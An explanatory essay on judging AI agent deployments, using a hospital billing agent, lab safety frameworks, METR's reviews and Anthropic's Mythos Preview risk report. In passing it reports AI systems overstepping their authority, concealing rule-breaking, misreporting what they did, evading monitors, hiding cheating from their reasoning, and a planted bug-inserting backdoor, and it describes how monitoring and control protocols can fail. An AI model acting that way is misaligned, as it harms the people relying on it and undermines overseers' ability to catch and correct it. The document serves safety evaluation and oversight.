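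Oversight is often the largest cost. If the engineer in Deployment A spends one minute reviewing each of 10,000 changes a month, that takes about 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. At $60 an hour, review costs $1 per task. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports a similar burden at OpenAI, where more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. A pilot that counted only successes would have left out this labour.

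Automatic monitoring also costs money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes a system that checks every token a model produces, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing bill. If the coding agent used 50 cents of computing per task, monitoring would add 10 cents, which is small next to the cost of a minute of an engineer's time. OpenAI had underestimated what one unreleased model could do, so it was not running this monitoring when the model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

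Not deploying a model also loses some benefit, but usually less than the deployment was expected to bring, because people put the resources to other uses. When OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments in August 2026, the allocation of computing chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%.

The hospital's alternatives include using an older model, releasing the new one more narrowly, having staff do the work, and delaying deployment. Evaluators can compare these options on the same sample of requests. Suppose the new agent is worth $2 more per task than staff doing the work by hand, and an older agent with a long record at the hospital is worth $1.80 more. The new agent's advantage over the older one is then only 20 cents per task, and a small increase in risk could outweigh it.

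Fairness is the source that changes most between tests and agents. Students need a chance to learn the material. For patients, the hospital can instead disclose that software changes their bills, give them a quick way to dispute a charge, and ask patient representatives about the plan before it starts. Consent is harder to get, since notice alone isn't agreement when a patient arrives by ambulance and can't choose a hospital by its billing software.

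Before the agent starts work, the hospital should break down its results by patient group, because failures may be concentrated in one group. If the average failure rate is 0.1% and every failure falls on the 5% of patients who have duplicate accounts, the rate is 2% for those patients and zero for everyone else. The hospital should check the complaints again after the pilot.

### Gathering the evidence

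Programme evaluators would start from the specification in the table above and the people the deployment affects, including billing staff, engineers, patients and insurers. Before collecting any data, they would agree on which answers would change the decision. For example, a hospital might decide to end the deployment if the agent saves less than $1 per task or if complaints rise by a tenth. This makes it harder for an enthusiastic manager to explain away a bad result.

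For the pilot, the evaluators could randomly assign 2,000 suitable requests to the agent or to staff and compare time, errors and complaints. Without random assignment, staff would probably give the agent the easy requests. If the results all have a price, a cost-benefit study can express them in dollars. A cost-effectiveness study can instead compare each option's cost per wrong bill prevented, which avoids putting a dollar figure on results that have no price, such as a patient's distress.

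Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, developed an earlier framework for decisions of this kind. They wrote about algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial and help child welfare agencies decide which reports of abuse to investigate. In their view, justifying the use of such an algorithm requires attention to at least three things:

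- validity: whether the algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict, in real use as well as in training
- value alignment: whether its goals and behaviour fit the values of the people it affects
- reliability: whether its results stay consistent across users, occasions and conditions

Coston and colleagues use "validity" in a sense close to Cizek's question about what a score means. They treat it as a precondition for the rest, since nobody can ask whether an algorithm predicts reoffending fairly if it actually predicts arrest. They also agree with Cizek that validity doesn't justify a use by itself. Their term "value alignment" is broader than an alignment claim because it covers privacy, transparency and fairness to communities. A hospital that adopted the term would therefore have to separate how the agent behaves from whether patients accept the arrangement.

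They also criticise checklists that ask whether a team has completed every step before release. Using such a list means taking release for granted, an attitude they call "deploy by default". They would rather ask whether an algorithm is appropriate in the setting at all, and have its proponents state exactly what benefit they expect. For the hospital, a sufficient answer would be "40 fewer staff hours a week on routine corrections" rather than "greater efficiency".

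Their work on prediction also shows how a pilot can mislead. A child welfare agency learns whether a child is later removed from home only if it investigates the report, so its data contain little information about the families it didn't investigate. Deployment A has the same gap because when the engineer rejects a change, nobody finds out what it would have cost on the live system. Even a long pilot of A would therefore provide little evidence for the $50,000 figure in B.

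The people in the pilot may also differ from those in the full deployment. Coston and colleagues report that in lending, differences between groups looked smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. A pilot in the two departments that volunteered could similarly miss problems in the rest of the hospital.

Staged release extends the pilot into a series of decisions. The agent could start on a copy, move to live changes that staff can undo, and later be allowed to make changes that they can't. Each step exposes more people to risk but also provides evidence that the previous step could not.

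### One failure rate and two deployments

Now suppose the agent's work is worth $2 per task in both deployments, after the cost of running it and checking its work. Suppose also that the 3,000 test tasks represent the work in both, which would take some showing in practice because the 100 hospitals may have different software. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for each. The expected net benefit per task is

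*b − p × (1 − c) × L*

where *b* is the benefit, *p* the failure rate, *c* the share of failures that the safeguards catch and *L* the loss from an uncaught failure.

In Deployment A, a failure rate of 0.1% means up to 10 failures a month. The engineer catches 9 and the remaining one costs $200, compared with a benefit of $20,000. Deployment B could have 1,000 failures a month. The automatic checks catch 500, and the remaining 500 cost $50,000 each, for a total of $25 million, compared with a benefit of $2 million.

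Setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even failure rate:

*p = b ÷ ((1 − c) × L)*

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly benefit | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Monthly loss at a 0.1% failure rate | $200 | $25,000,000 |
| Break-even failure rate | 10% | 0.008% |
| Failure-free tests needed to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence | About 30 | About 37,500 |

The 3,000 clean tests are a hundred times as many as A needs and less than a tenth of what B needs. They show the same thing about the agent in both cases, but how precise the claim about the agent has to be depends on the use.

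A manager would want Deployment A to do better than break even. At a 10% failure rate, it would produce 1,000 failures a month for no net benefit, and an engineer handling that many might not keep catching 90% of them.

The $25 million is an upper figure, because the true failure rate could be well below 0.1%. A milder estimate comes from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before testing. After 3,000 clean tests, it gives an expected rate of 1 in 3,002. The expected loss in B would then be about $8.3 million a month, still four times the benefit.

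The break-even formula doesn't include task volume. At a 0.1% failure rate, B would lose money on the average task even if it handled only 10,000 tasks a month. Volume determines how much the hospitals lose before somebody stops the agent.

The contractor could strengthen the case for B by running the 37,500 tests, but testing doesn't make the agent safer and might produce failures. An agent that fails once in 20,000 tasks is good enough for B, but it has only a 15% chance of passing all 37,500 tests. The contractor could instead keep the existing evidence and change the deployment. If the checks caught 96% of failures, or if better backups cut the loss from an uncaught failure to $4,000, B would break even at a failure rate of 0.1%.

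It could also start with A and use the real work as evidence. At 10,000 tasks a month, with reviewers who catch 90% of failures, a little over four months without a detected failure would support the 0.008% limit. This works only if the agent behaves on the copy as it would on the live system, which it might not do if it can tell the two apart.

The result also depends on the alternative to the agent. So far the calculation has assumed that staff never destroy a record. Suppose they do so in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, with the same chance of somebody catching the mistake and the same loss if nobody does. Replacing them with the agent removes those losses, so B's break-even rate rises from 0.008% to 0.018%, and the number of clean tests it needs falls to about 16,700. A hospital that has never measured its staff's error rate can't do this calculation, and may demand far more of the agent than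 of the people it replaces.

### Where expected value falls short

An expected-value calculation lets large gains offset any loss, but a hospital that doesn't survive a loss can't collect later gains. If a deployment has a 1% chance each month of causing such a loss, it has only about a 55% chance of running for five years without one, however large its average monthly profit. For harm of this kind, the managers need a limit on the probability of the loss, or a safeguard that makes it impossible, such as a backup that the agent has no permission to change or delete.

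The calculation is even less useful for catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic. Nobody has a good estimate of the probability or a sensible way to value the harm, and multiplying two guesses can produce almost any answer. A developer may do better to show that the deployed model can't lead to the catastrophe.

The sum also leaves out who gains and who loses. The hospitals would receive the $2 per task, but much of the $50,000 might fall on patients who never agreed to the risk. A calculated profit means that the hospitals could compensate those patients and still come out ahead, not that they will. The managers could commit to paying for the harm and see whether the deployment is still worth it, though money can't make up for every harm.

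Correlated failures can make a deployment much more dangerous without changing the average failure rate. All 100 hospitals would run the same agent, so one unusual software update could cause the same mistake everywhere. Suppose such an update has a 1% chance of occurring in any month, and the agent fails in 10% of its tasks when it occurs and never fails otherwise. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, and the expected loss is still $25 million a month. But 99 months out of 100 have no losses, and the remaining one costs $2.5 billion. A pilot in an ordinary month would not reveal this risk. Introducing the agent at one hospital at a time, with a pause after every update, would limit the damage much better than running another thousand ordinary tests.

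### The argument that rivals have similar models

If staff errors belong in the comparison, the harm that other companies' models would do anyway seems to belong there too. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a developer may argue that withholding its own equally capable model would prevent very little harm. This is an argument about marginal risk, which is the risk added relative to some baseline, in this case the rivals' models.

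Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of the frameworks referred in some form to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

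Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a fuller defence. It argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safety measures while others carry on without them, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals do. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies proceeding partly by comparing itself with rivals, it promises to explain what it knows about them, how the comparison affected its assessment and what benefits it expects. The comparison can also make its obligations stricter. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

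The argument is sound in some cases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers the added risk minimal when a model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Blocking the coding agent from explaining a well-known hacking technique would achieve little if anyone can find an explanation with a search engine.

The comparison with rivals applies much less well to accidents. If a rival's agent destroys records at another hospital, the patients at this one are no safer. The harm from a badly behaved model grows with the number of people who depend on it, so each new deployment adds to the harm. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut maintenance because a competitor has had more crashes. The comparison therefore does not help justify Deployment B.

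Even for deliberate misuse, the total risk stays the same only under conditions that may not hold. Criminals must know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily, and the two models together must be no more useful than either is alone. The developer must also judge its rival's capabilities and safeguards correctly, mostly from outside. Williams and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. A company that wants to release also has a motive to overestimate how dangerous its rival's model is.

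Marginal risk is even harder to apply to loss of control over an AI system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates marginal risk by starting from the risk without language models, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so the second model nearly doubles the risk.

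When the total risk is very high, a small marginal risk can even be misleading. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, attacks the concept as a way of excusing unacceptable risks, and a commenter there works through an example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Whoever builds one first settles the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that the AI is not aligned well enough to prevent disaster. The chance of disaster is

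*0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.28%*

With two developers, the risk would be 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. But the same is true of each of the three. Their separate contributions add up to less than 9 points, although the risk would be zero if all three stopped. The comparison correctly shows that one developer can't achieve much by withdrawing alone. It doesn't show that the risk is acceptable, and it leaves out the option of agreeing to stop together.

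Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems hold all the owners liable.

The argument can also be self-reinforcing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises a related concern that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still favors a company being honest about its constraints over leaving promises in place that it won't follow in practice.

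A justification based on marginal risk depends heavily on whether the baseline is updated as new models come out. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 5% to the risk from everything already on the market. After 20 releases, the risk could be almost 2.7 times as high, even if every developer followed the rule. If the rule used the 2023 baseline instead, a second 5% increase would break it.

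## Deciding who makes each judgment

If the coding agent's evaluators work for the company that sells it, and their managers have already announced a launch date, the evaluators have a reason to read vague transcripts generously. The company could give the two judgments to different people, a remedy that American regulators of toxic chemicals debated in the early 1980s.

### The National Research Council's advice on risk

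Critics of the regulatory agencies suspected that officials' policy preferences were influencing their scientific findings. Some proposed moving the scientific work to a central body with no power to regulate. Congress asked for a study, and the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessors use evidence to estimate how much harm a substance does to the people exposed to it. Managers consider that estimate along with costs, practicality and politics, then choose a response, such as a ban or a warning label.

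The Council wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and on paper. It said an agency should publish a written assessment that separates its scientific grounds from its policy grounds before deciding whether to regulate a substance. But it advised against putting assessors and managers in separate organisations, because managers need the assessors' help to interpret an estimate, and assessors need to know which options the managers are comparing. Separate organisations might also set different priorities and delay each other.

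Moving the assessors wouldn't have removed policy from their work either. The Council identified about 50 points in a cancer assessment where the evidence allows more than one reasonable inference, like the borderline tumours in Douglas's example. It recommended that the government write common guidelines for these choices in advance, so that nobody could pick an inference to suit a particular case.

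Two later reports from the Council dealt with a different failure, in which assessors work alone and answer questions the decision-makers aren't asking. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that an assessment can be scientifically sound and still be useless for the decision. It recommended that officials, scientists and the people affected frame the question together at the start and return to it as results came in. *Science and Decisions* (2009) added a planning phase before the assessment, in which managers and assessors list the available options and agree on what information would help them choose. It still maintained that managers must not influence the findings.

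The coding agent's evaluators could easily make this mistake. Their 3,000 clean tests were far more than they needed for Deployment A (the copy with an engineer's review) and far fewer than they needed for Deployment B (direct control of 100 hospitals' live systems). If those were the only options, an hour's conversation with the managers could have spared the evaluators most of the testing for A or shown them that B required far more.

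### Who decides at three AI companies

The table shows who makes each judgment under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Who states the claim | Who can challenge it | Who approves deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts, who draft the risk report | Other staff, and outside reviewers in some cases | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
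| OpenAI | Staff who evaluate the model and its safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders | Senior leadership, overseen by a committee of the board |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write a safety case | The company's governance bodies | The same governance bodies |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The experts who draft the assessment make neither decision. After the two officials decide, Anthropic tells its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. It needs their approval only if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role.

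Several rules make it easier to challenge the decision. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted risk report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. But Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge the conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments will usually arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it is working towards finishing the review before the board sees the report.

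Anthropic's August 2026 risk report separates the judgments fairly well, at least in how it is organized. It numbers its claims about the models, such as "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and describes the review before internal deployment in a different section. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can't really count as an outside opinion because Anthropic develops Claude.

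OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. After the Hugging Face breach, the company announced that it would rewrite the framework that sets these rules, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. It said that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but not that they must be.

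OpenAI has also begun to ask for written arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation, as an aspiration. For deployment, its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to explaining in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is a good example for the hospital to follow because it records the reasons for the decision separately from the test results.

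OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows how closely the two judgments can be connected. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in staying within its authority and in telling users what it had done. Jain also described a trade-off, since the model persisted with difficult tasks better than its predecessors. Tests can measure overreach and persistence, but somebody has to decide how much overreach to accept for the sake of persistence. A hospital that confines its agent to a copy of the billing system might reasonably choose more persistence than one that gives its agent live access.

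Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, the point at which its abilities could lead to severe harm. The company makes the model generally available only after a governance body finds the case adequate. The 2025 version extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. Because the same body judges the argument and controls the release, readers can't tell from an approval how strong it thought the alignment claim was.

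### Outside auditors and the power to stop a release

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. It has named four assessors for the first stage, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
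- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

Under this arrangement, OpenAI still states the alignment claim and approves the deployment, while the assessors can challenge the claim and publish their own findings. They may have deep access, including to source code and unreleased models, but none of the four roles includes approving a release.

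The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "independent verification of safety claims" and "power to stop" as two separate gaps in the law. A country could require independent verification without creating a power to stop. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed both. He wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test models, and regulators to have the power to block a release or an internal deployment.

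Somebody also needs the power to reverse an approval. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who combined public disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to describe one typical developer. They found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no publicly named role that can withdraw that approval. A company may have assigned this power privately. The hospital should record who holds it before the agent starts work, because otherwise an engineer who finds a deleted record at 2 a.m. may not know whom to call.

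### What METR endorsed in Anthropic's pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because it described the level of risk without arguing that Anthropic had met a limit set in advance. An internal team and METR both reviewed it.

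METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low, but its support for the three main claims behind that conclusion varies:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions | Mostly agree |

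METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests, or to act on bad goals, without revealing this in its written reasoning. If so, the clean results from Anthropic's alignment assessment would be weaker evidence than the company supposed. METR considered this unlikely and still accepted the conclusion that the risk was low, partly because the model's limited abilities would have made serious sabotage difficult. METR was therefore more confident that the risk was low than that the model was aligned, so its review does not prove that the model was aligned.

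METR's review doesn't endorse the deployment either. The report covered only sabotage, not other dangers such as helping novices make biological weapons, and METR didn't weigh the model's benefits against its risks. Anthropic had also deployed the model before the review began.

The most useful result came from METR's questions. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In Google's small training run, such pressure taught a model to mention less of its cheating. The correction is good evidence for letting outsiders question a claim, since Anthropic's own staff had already drafted and reviewed the report.

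METR still depended heavily on what Anthropic told it. It wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees separately, but had interviewed only one. It also couldn't verify the estimates of how much computing went into the models. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication, but made no changes.

The date of an endorsement matters because evidence that appears after a model's release can support the developer's conclusion but can't justify the decision to release. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk that Opus 4.6 would automate research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release in February, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

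Published reviews may also be a biased sample. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it. If 10 companies joined such a scheme and the 3 with the worst results left, the public would see only the 7 better reviews and wouldn't know the other companies had taken part.

### One team or two

The best argument for a single team is that the people who ran the tests know which results are fragile. They remember that 40 of the tasks used an old database, a detail that a summary may leave out. A single team also costs less, which matters to a small developer. The case for two teams is that people whose bonuses depend on a launch shouldn't make the final decision about what counts as a failure.

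A single team is failing if it resolves nearly all its doubtful cases in favour of launching. The company can check for this by asking outsiders to regrade 100 vague transcripts. If the team counted 80 of them as honest reports and the outsiders count 50, the team's reporting rate is probably too high. The outsiders should grade before they read the team's explanations. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that people who review an agent's code tend to accept the agent's account of it, and reviewers could do the same with a colleague's.

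Dividing the work between assessors and managers can fail in the way the National Research Council described, when the assessors deliver a precise number that the managers can't use. Repeated requests for extra tests after the final report are an early sign of this. A sensible compromise is for both teams to write the assessment question together and for the managers to stay out of the grading until it is finished.

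The stakes should determine whether the second team comes from outside the company. METR's pilot review took about ten weeks. In Deployment A, a delay that long would cost the hospital about $45,000 in lost benefits, while the expected loss from failures is at most $200 a month if the evaluators' limit of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks is right. In Deployment B, the same delay would cost about $4.5 million, which is less than a fifth of what the agent could lose in a month at that failure rate.

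### Fixing the claim before the launch decision

Suppose the company plans to claim that the agent plainly reports at least 98% of its failures, and sets a launch date of March 1. In February the graders' strict count is only 96%, with 25 vague reports and 15 concealed failures out of 1,000. The marketing team suggests claiming instead that the agent "conceals fewer than 2% of its failures", which is true of the same transcripts because 15 out of 1,000 is 1.5%. But the hospital's engineer uses the reports to decide where to look, and a vague report may not help much.

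Writing the claim down before anyone decides on the launch makes such a change visible. But evaluators learn from testing and may have good reasons to restate a claim, which Cizek's two-way arrow between claim and evidence allows. They might discover, for example, that their definition of a failure left out corrupted backups, and a rule against any change would then force them to publish a claim they know is badly worded.

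The company can allow changes to the claim if it dates each version, gives the reason and tests the new wording on fresh tasks, because old results can't test a claim that was written to fit them. Reviewers should also record which version they read. METR (2026) did this for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report by tying its review to the February 11 text and covering later changes in a second review. The clearest sign of failure is a claim that gets narrower or vaguer after the company sets a launch date, while the deployment it is meant to support stays the same, though it is worse if nobody writes the claim down until after the launch.

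### Giving affected outsiders a say

Much of the harm from a wrong bill falls on patients, so they have a reasonable claim to be heard before the hospital gives the agent live access. They may also know things the managers don't, such as how long it takes to get a debt collector to stop calling. The same argument applies to AI developers, whose decisions affect many people who never agreed to them. OpenAI writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks.

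The objections to consultation are that it takes time, that companies can't show confidential material to everyone, and that well-funded groups may dominate. Patients also have no special knowledge of how often the agent deletes records, and they couldn't find out by voting. They should therefore have a say in which failures the evaluators look for, how bad each one is, and what safeguards or compensation would make the deployment acceptable. Their representatives could do this in two meetings, one before the evaluators write the claim and one before the managers decide whether to deploy.

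Consultation is failing if the hospital holds the first meeting after signing the contract, or if it can't name anything that the patients' comments changed. Consultation has too much influence if the evaluators understate a failure rate because patients or hospital staff object to it.

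## Reading a published assessment: Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The same day it issued a companion document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the risk that the model, acting on its own, would contribute to serious harm later. The two documents contain three conclusions that seem to conflict:

- Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released.
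- The overall risk from its misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models".
- Anthropic would not make it generally available.

All three conclusions can hold at once, because one describes the model's behaviour, one describes the risk from using it in a particular way, and one is a decision about who gets access. This will confuse anyone who treats "aligned", "low-risk" and "ready for release" as one judgment.

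### How a better-behaved model can be riskier

Anthropic compares Claude Mythos Preview to a mountain guide. A careful, expert guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Mythos Preview behaved better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In adversarial tests, misuse attempts succeeded less than half as often, and deception-related behaviour also fell by more than half. But it was far better at research and engineering, so its rare failures could do more damage. In one case, a researcher asked an earlier version to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful, and it shut down everyone's similar evaluations despite specific warnings to be careful.

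Anthropic gives two further reasons. A more capable model often works in ways that ordinary users find hard to follow, which makes casual supervision less effective. People also give it more access and watch it less, as Anthropic's staff did.

The hospital could see the same effect if it replaced its coding agent with a better one:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless actions per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
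| Tasks a month | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Reckless actions a month | 10 | 8 |
| Share that nobody catches in time | 10% | 20% |
| Loss from each uncaught action | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected monthly loss | $1,000 | $8,000 |

The new agent is one-fifth as likely to act recklessly in any one task, and the monthly total of reckless actions also falls, but the expected loss is eight times as high. Much of the increase comes from the hospital's choices about workload, supervision and access, which it could reverse without changing the agent.

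Uncertainty also accounts for part of the higher rating. Anthropic had used its experience with earlier models as evidence about each new one, but it gave that experience less weight for Mythos Preview because the model was a bigger step up in capability than previous releases. A risk estimate can rise because the evidence is weaker, even if nobody has found worse behaviour.

### Why Anthropic limited the release

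Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them, without human help. This skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic says it withheld general access "largely" for this reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to do so. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work.

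The main reason was therefore concern about what people might do with the model. A perfectly honest model that never exceeded its instructions would raise the same concern, because an attacker can ask for help in the same words as a defender. The word "largely" means there may have been other reasons, but the decision is not evidence that Mythos Preview was badly aligned.

Alignment evidence did affect two other decisions. One was whether to let staff use an early version as an agent in their ordinary tools. Anthropic held that version back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, the company's first release gate for internal use. The team found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model on February 24.

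The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored use. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In a few cases the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic says the review missed this behaviour because it included too little of the long-running work in which such behaviour occurs, and because rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find.

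Anthropic's other decision was to urge its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. This advice depended directly on what the company had learned about the model's behaviour.

### The two estimates behind the risk rating

For a model to cause the kind of harm that the Update covers, it has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic assesses these separately. In symbols, the structure is

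*chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds*

although Anthropic expresses both estimates in words and never multiplies numbers. It calls the first an assessment of alignment and the second an assessment of monitoring and security.

For the first estimate, Anthropic had to interpret an absence of evidence. Its tests had found reckless shortcuts but no hidden goals, and there are three possible explanations:

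1. The model has no unknown dangerous tendencies.
2. It has them and hid them during the assessment.
3. It has them, but the assessment never created the conditions that bring them out.

Anthropic thinks the second possibility is unlikely because the model is poor at keeping secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview wrote out long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic's evidence against the third possibility is monitored use by its own staff, which probably gave the model real opportunities to cause the harms in question. Anthropic concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of them.

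An experiment shows why the third explanation can't be dismissed. Researchers trained a model to start putting bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's auditors failed to detect this behaviour, although they had succeeded in three earlier exercises with misaligned models. Anthropic replies that its monitoring did catch the behaviour, and that the conditions that triggered it did not occur in the company's current work. That reply is fair for April 2026, but a new tool with a different kind of memory could make it out of date.

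The second estimate covers safeguards such as automated monitoring of the model's work, review of its code and limits on its access. Most of the monitoring happens after the model has acted, so it protects better against damage that staff can undo. Anthropic considers six routes to serious harm, including sabotage of safety research and the model copying itself to an outside computer, and rates the factors that reduce the risk of each. Of the 21 ratings, 11 are "moderate", 10 are "weak" and none is "strong".

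Several moderate protections can together make the risk very low if they fail independently. But Anthropic uses the same evidence about how well the model can hide its behavior to estimate both whether it has bad intentions and whether monitors would catch it. If the model is better at hiding than it appeared in tests, it may have concealed bad intentions from the auditors and may also get past the monitors.

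Suppose, using invented numbers, that the secrecy tests have a 90% chance of being right. If they are right, the model has a 1% chance of attempting harm, and an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding. If they are wrong, those chances rise to 10% and 90%. Averaging each chance separately gives 1.9% for an attempt and 18% for success, which multiply to about 0.34%. The correct chance of a successful attempt is 0.99%, nearly three times as high, and almost all of it comes from the case in which the tests are wrong.

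The "very low" rating for Mythos Preview also depends on the model's limited release. Anthropic left out routes to harm through outside use because so few outsiders had access. Its February risk report on the widely available Opus 4.6 had included sabotage inside other AI developers and inside governments. The Mythos Preview rating is therefore not a reason to release the model to everyone.

### Sorting the sentences

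A reader can take the two documents apart by asking what each sentence is about and what evidence would count against it.

| Statement, in substance | Kind of statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| This is the best-aligned model we have released | Alignment claim | An earlier model behaving better in comparable tests |
| It has no significant, consistent harmful goals | Alignment claim | Signs of one aim across unrelated tasks |
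| Monitoring would probably reveal flagrant misconduct | Claim about safeguards | Planted misconduct that goes unnoticed |
| The risk is very low, but higher than before | Claim about risk, which combines the model, its safeguards and its use | A serious flaw in any of the three |
| Its cyber skills are the main reason for limiting access | Reason for a deployment decision | A record of the company deciding on other grounds |
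| Its potential benefits justify its risks | Deployment justification | Small benefits, larger risks or a better alternative |
| Partners should avoid uses with hard-to-reverse harm | Condition on deployment | Evidence that such uses are safe enough |

For every route to harm, Anthropic lists the model's "likely lack of propensity" as a mitigating factor, alongside monitoring and code review. This is an alignment claim, because it describes the model's own tendencies. If the claim is false, that protection is gone, but code review is still in place. A reader who counts the claim as a safeguard may therefore overestimate the number of barriers.

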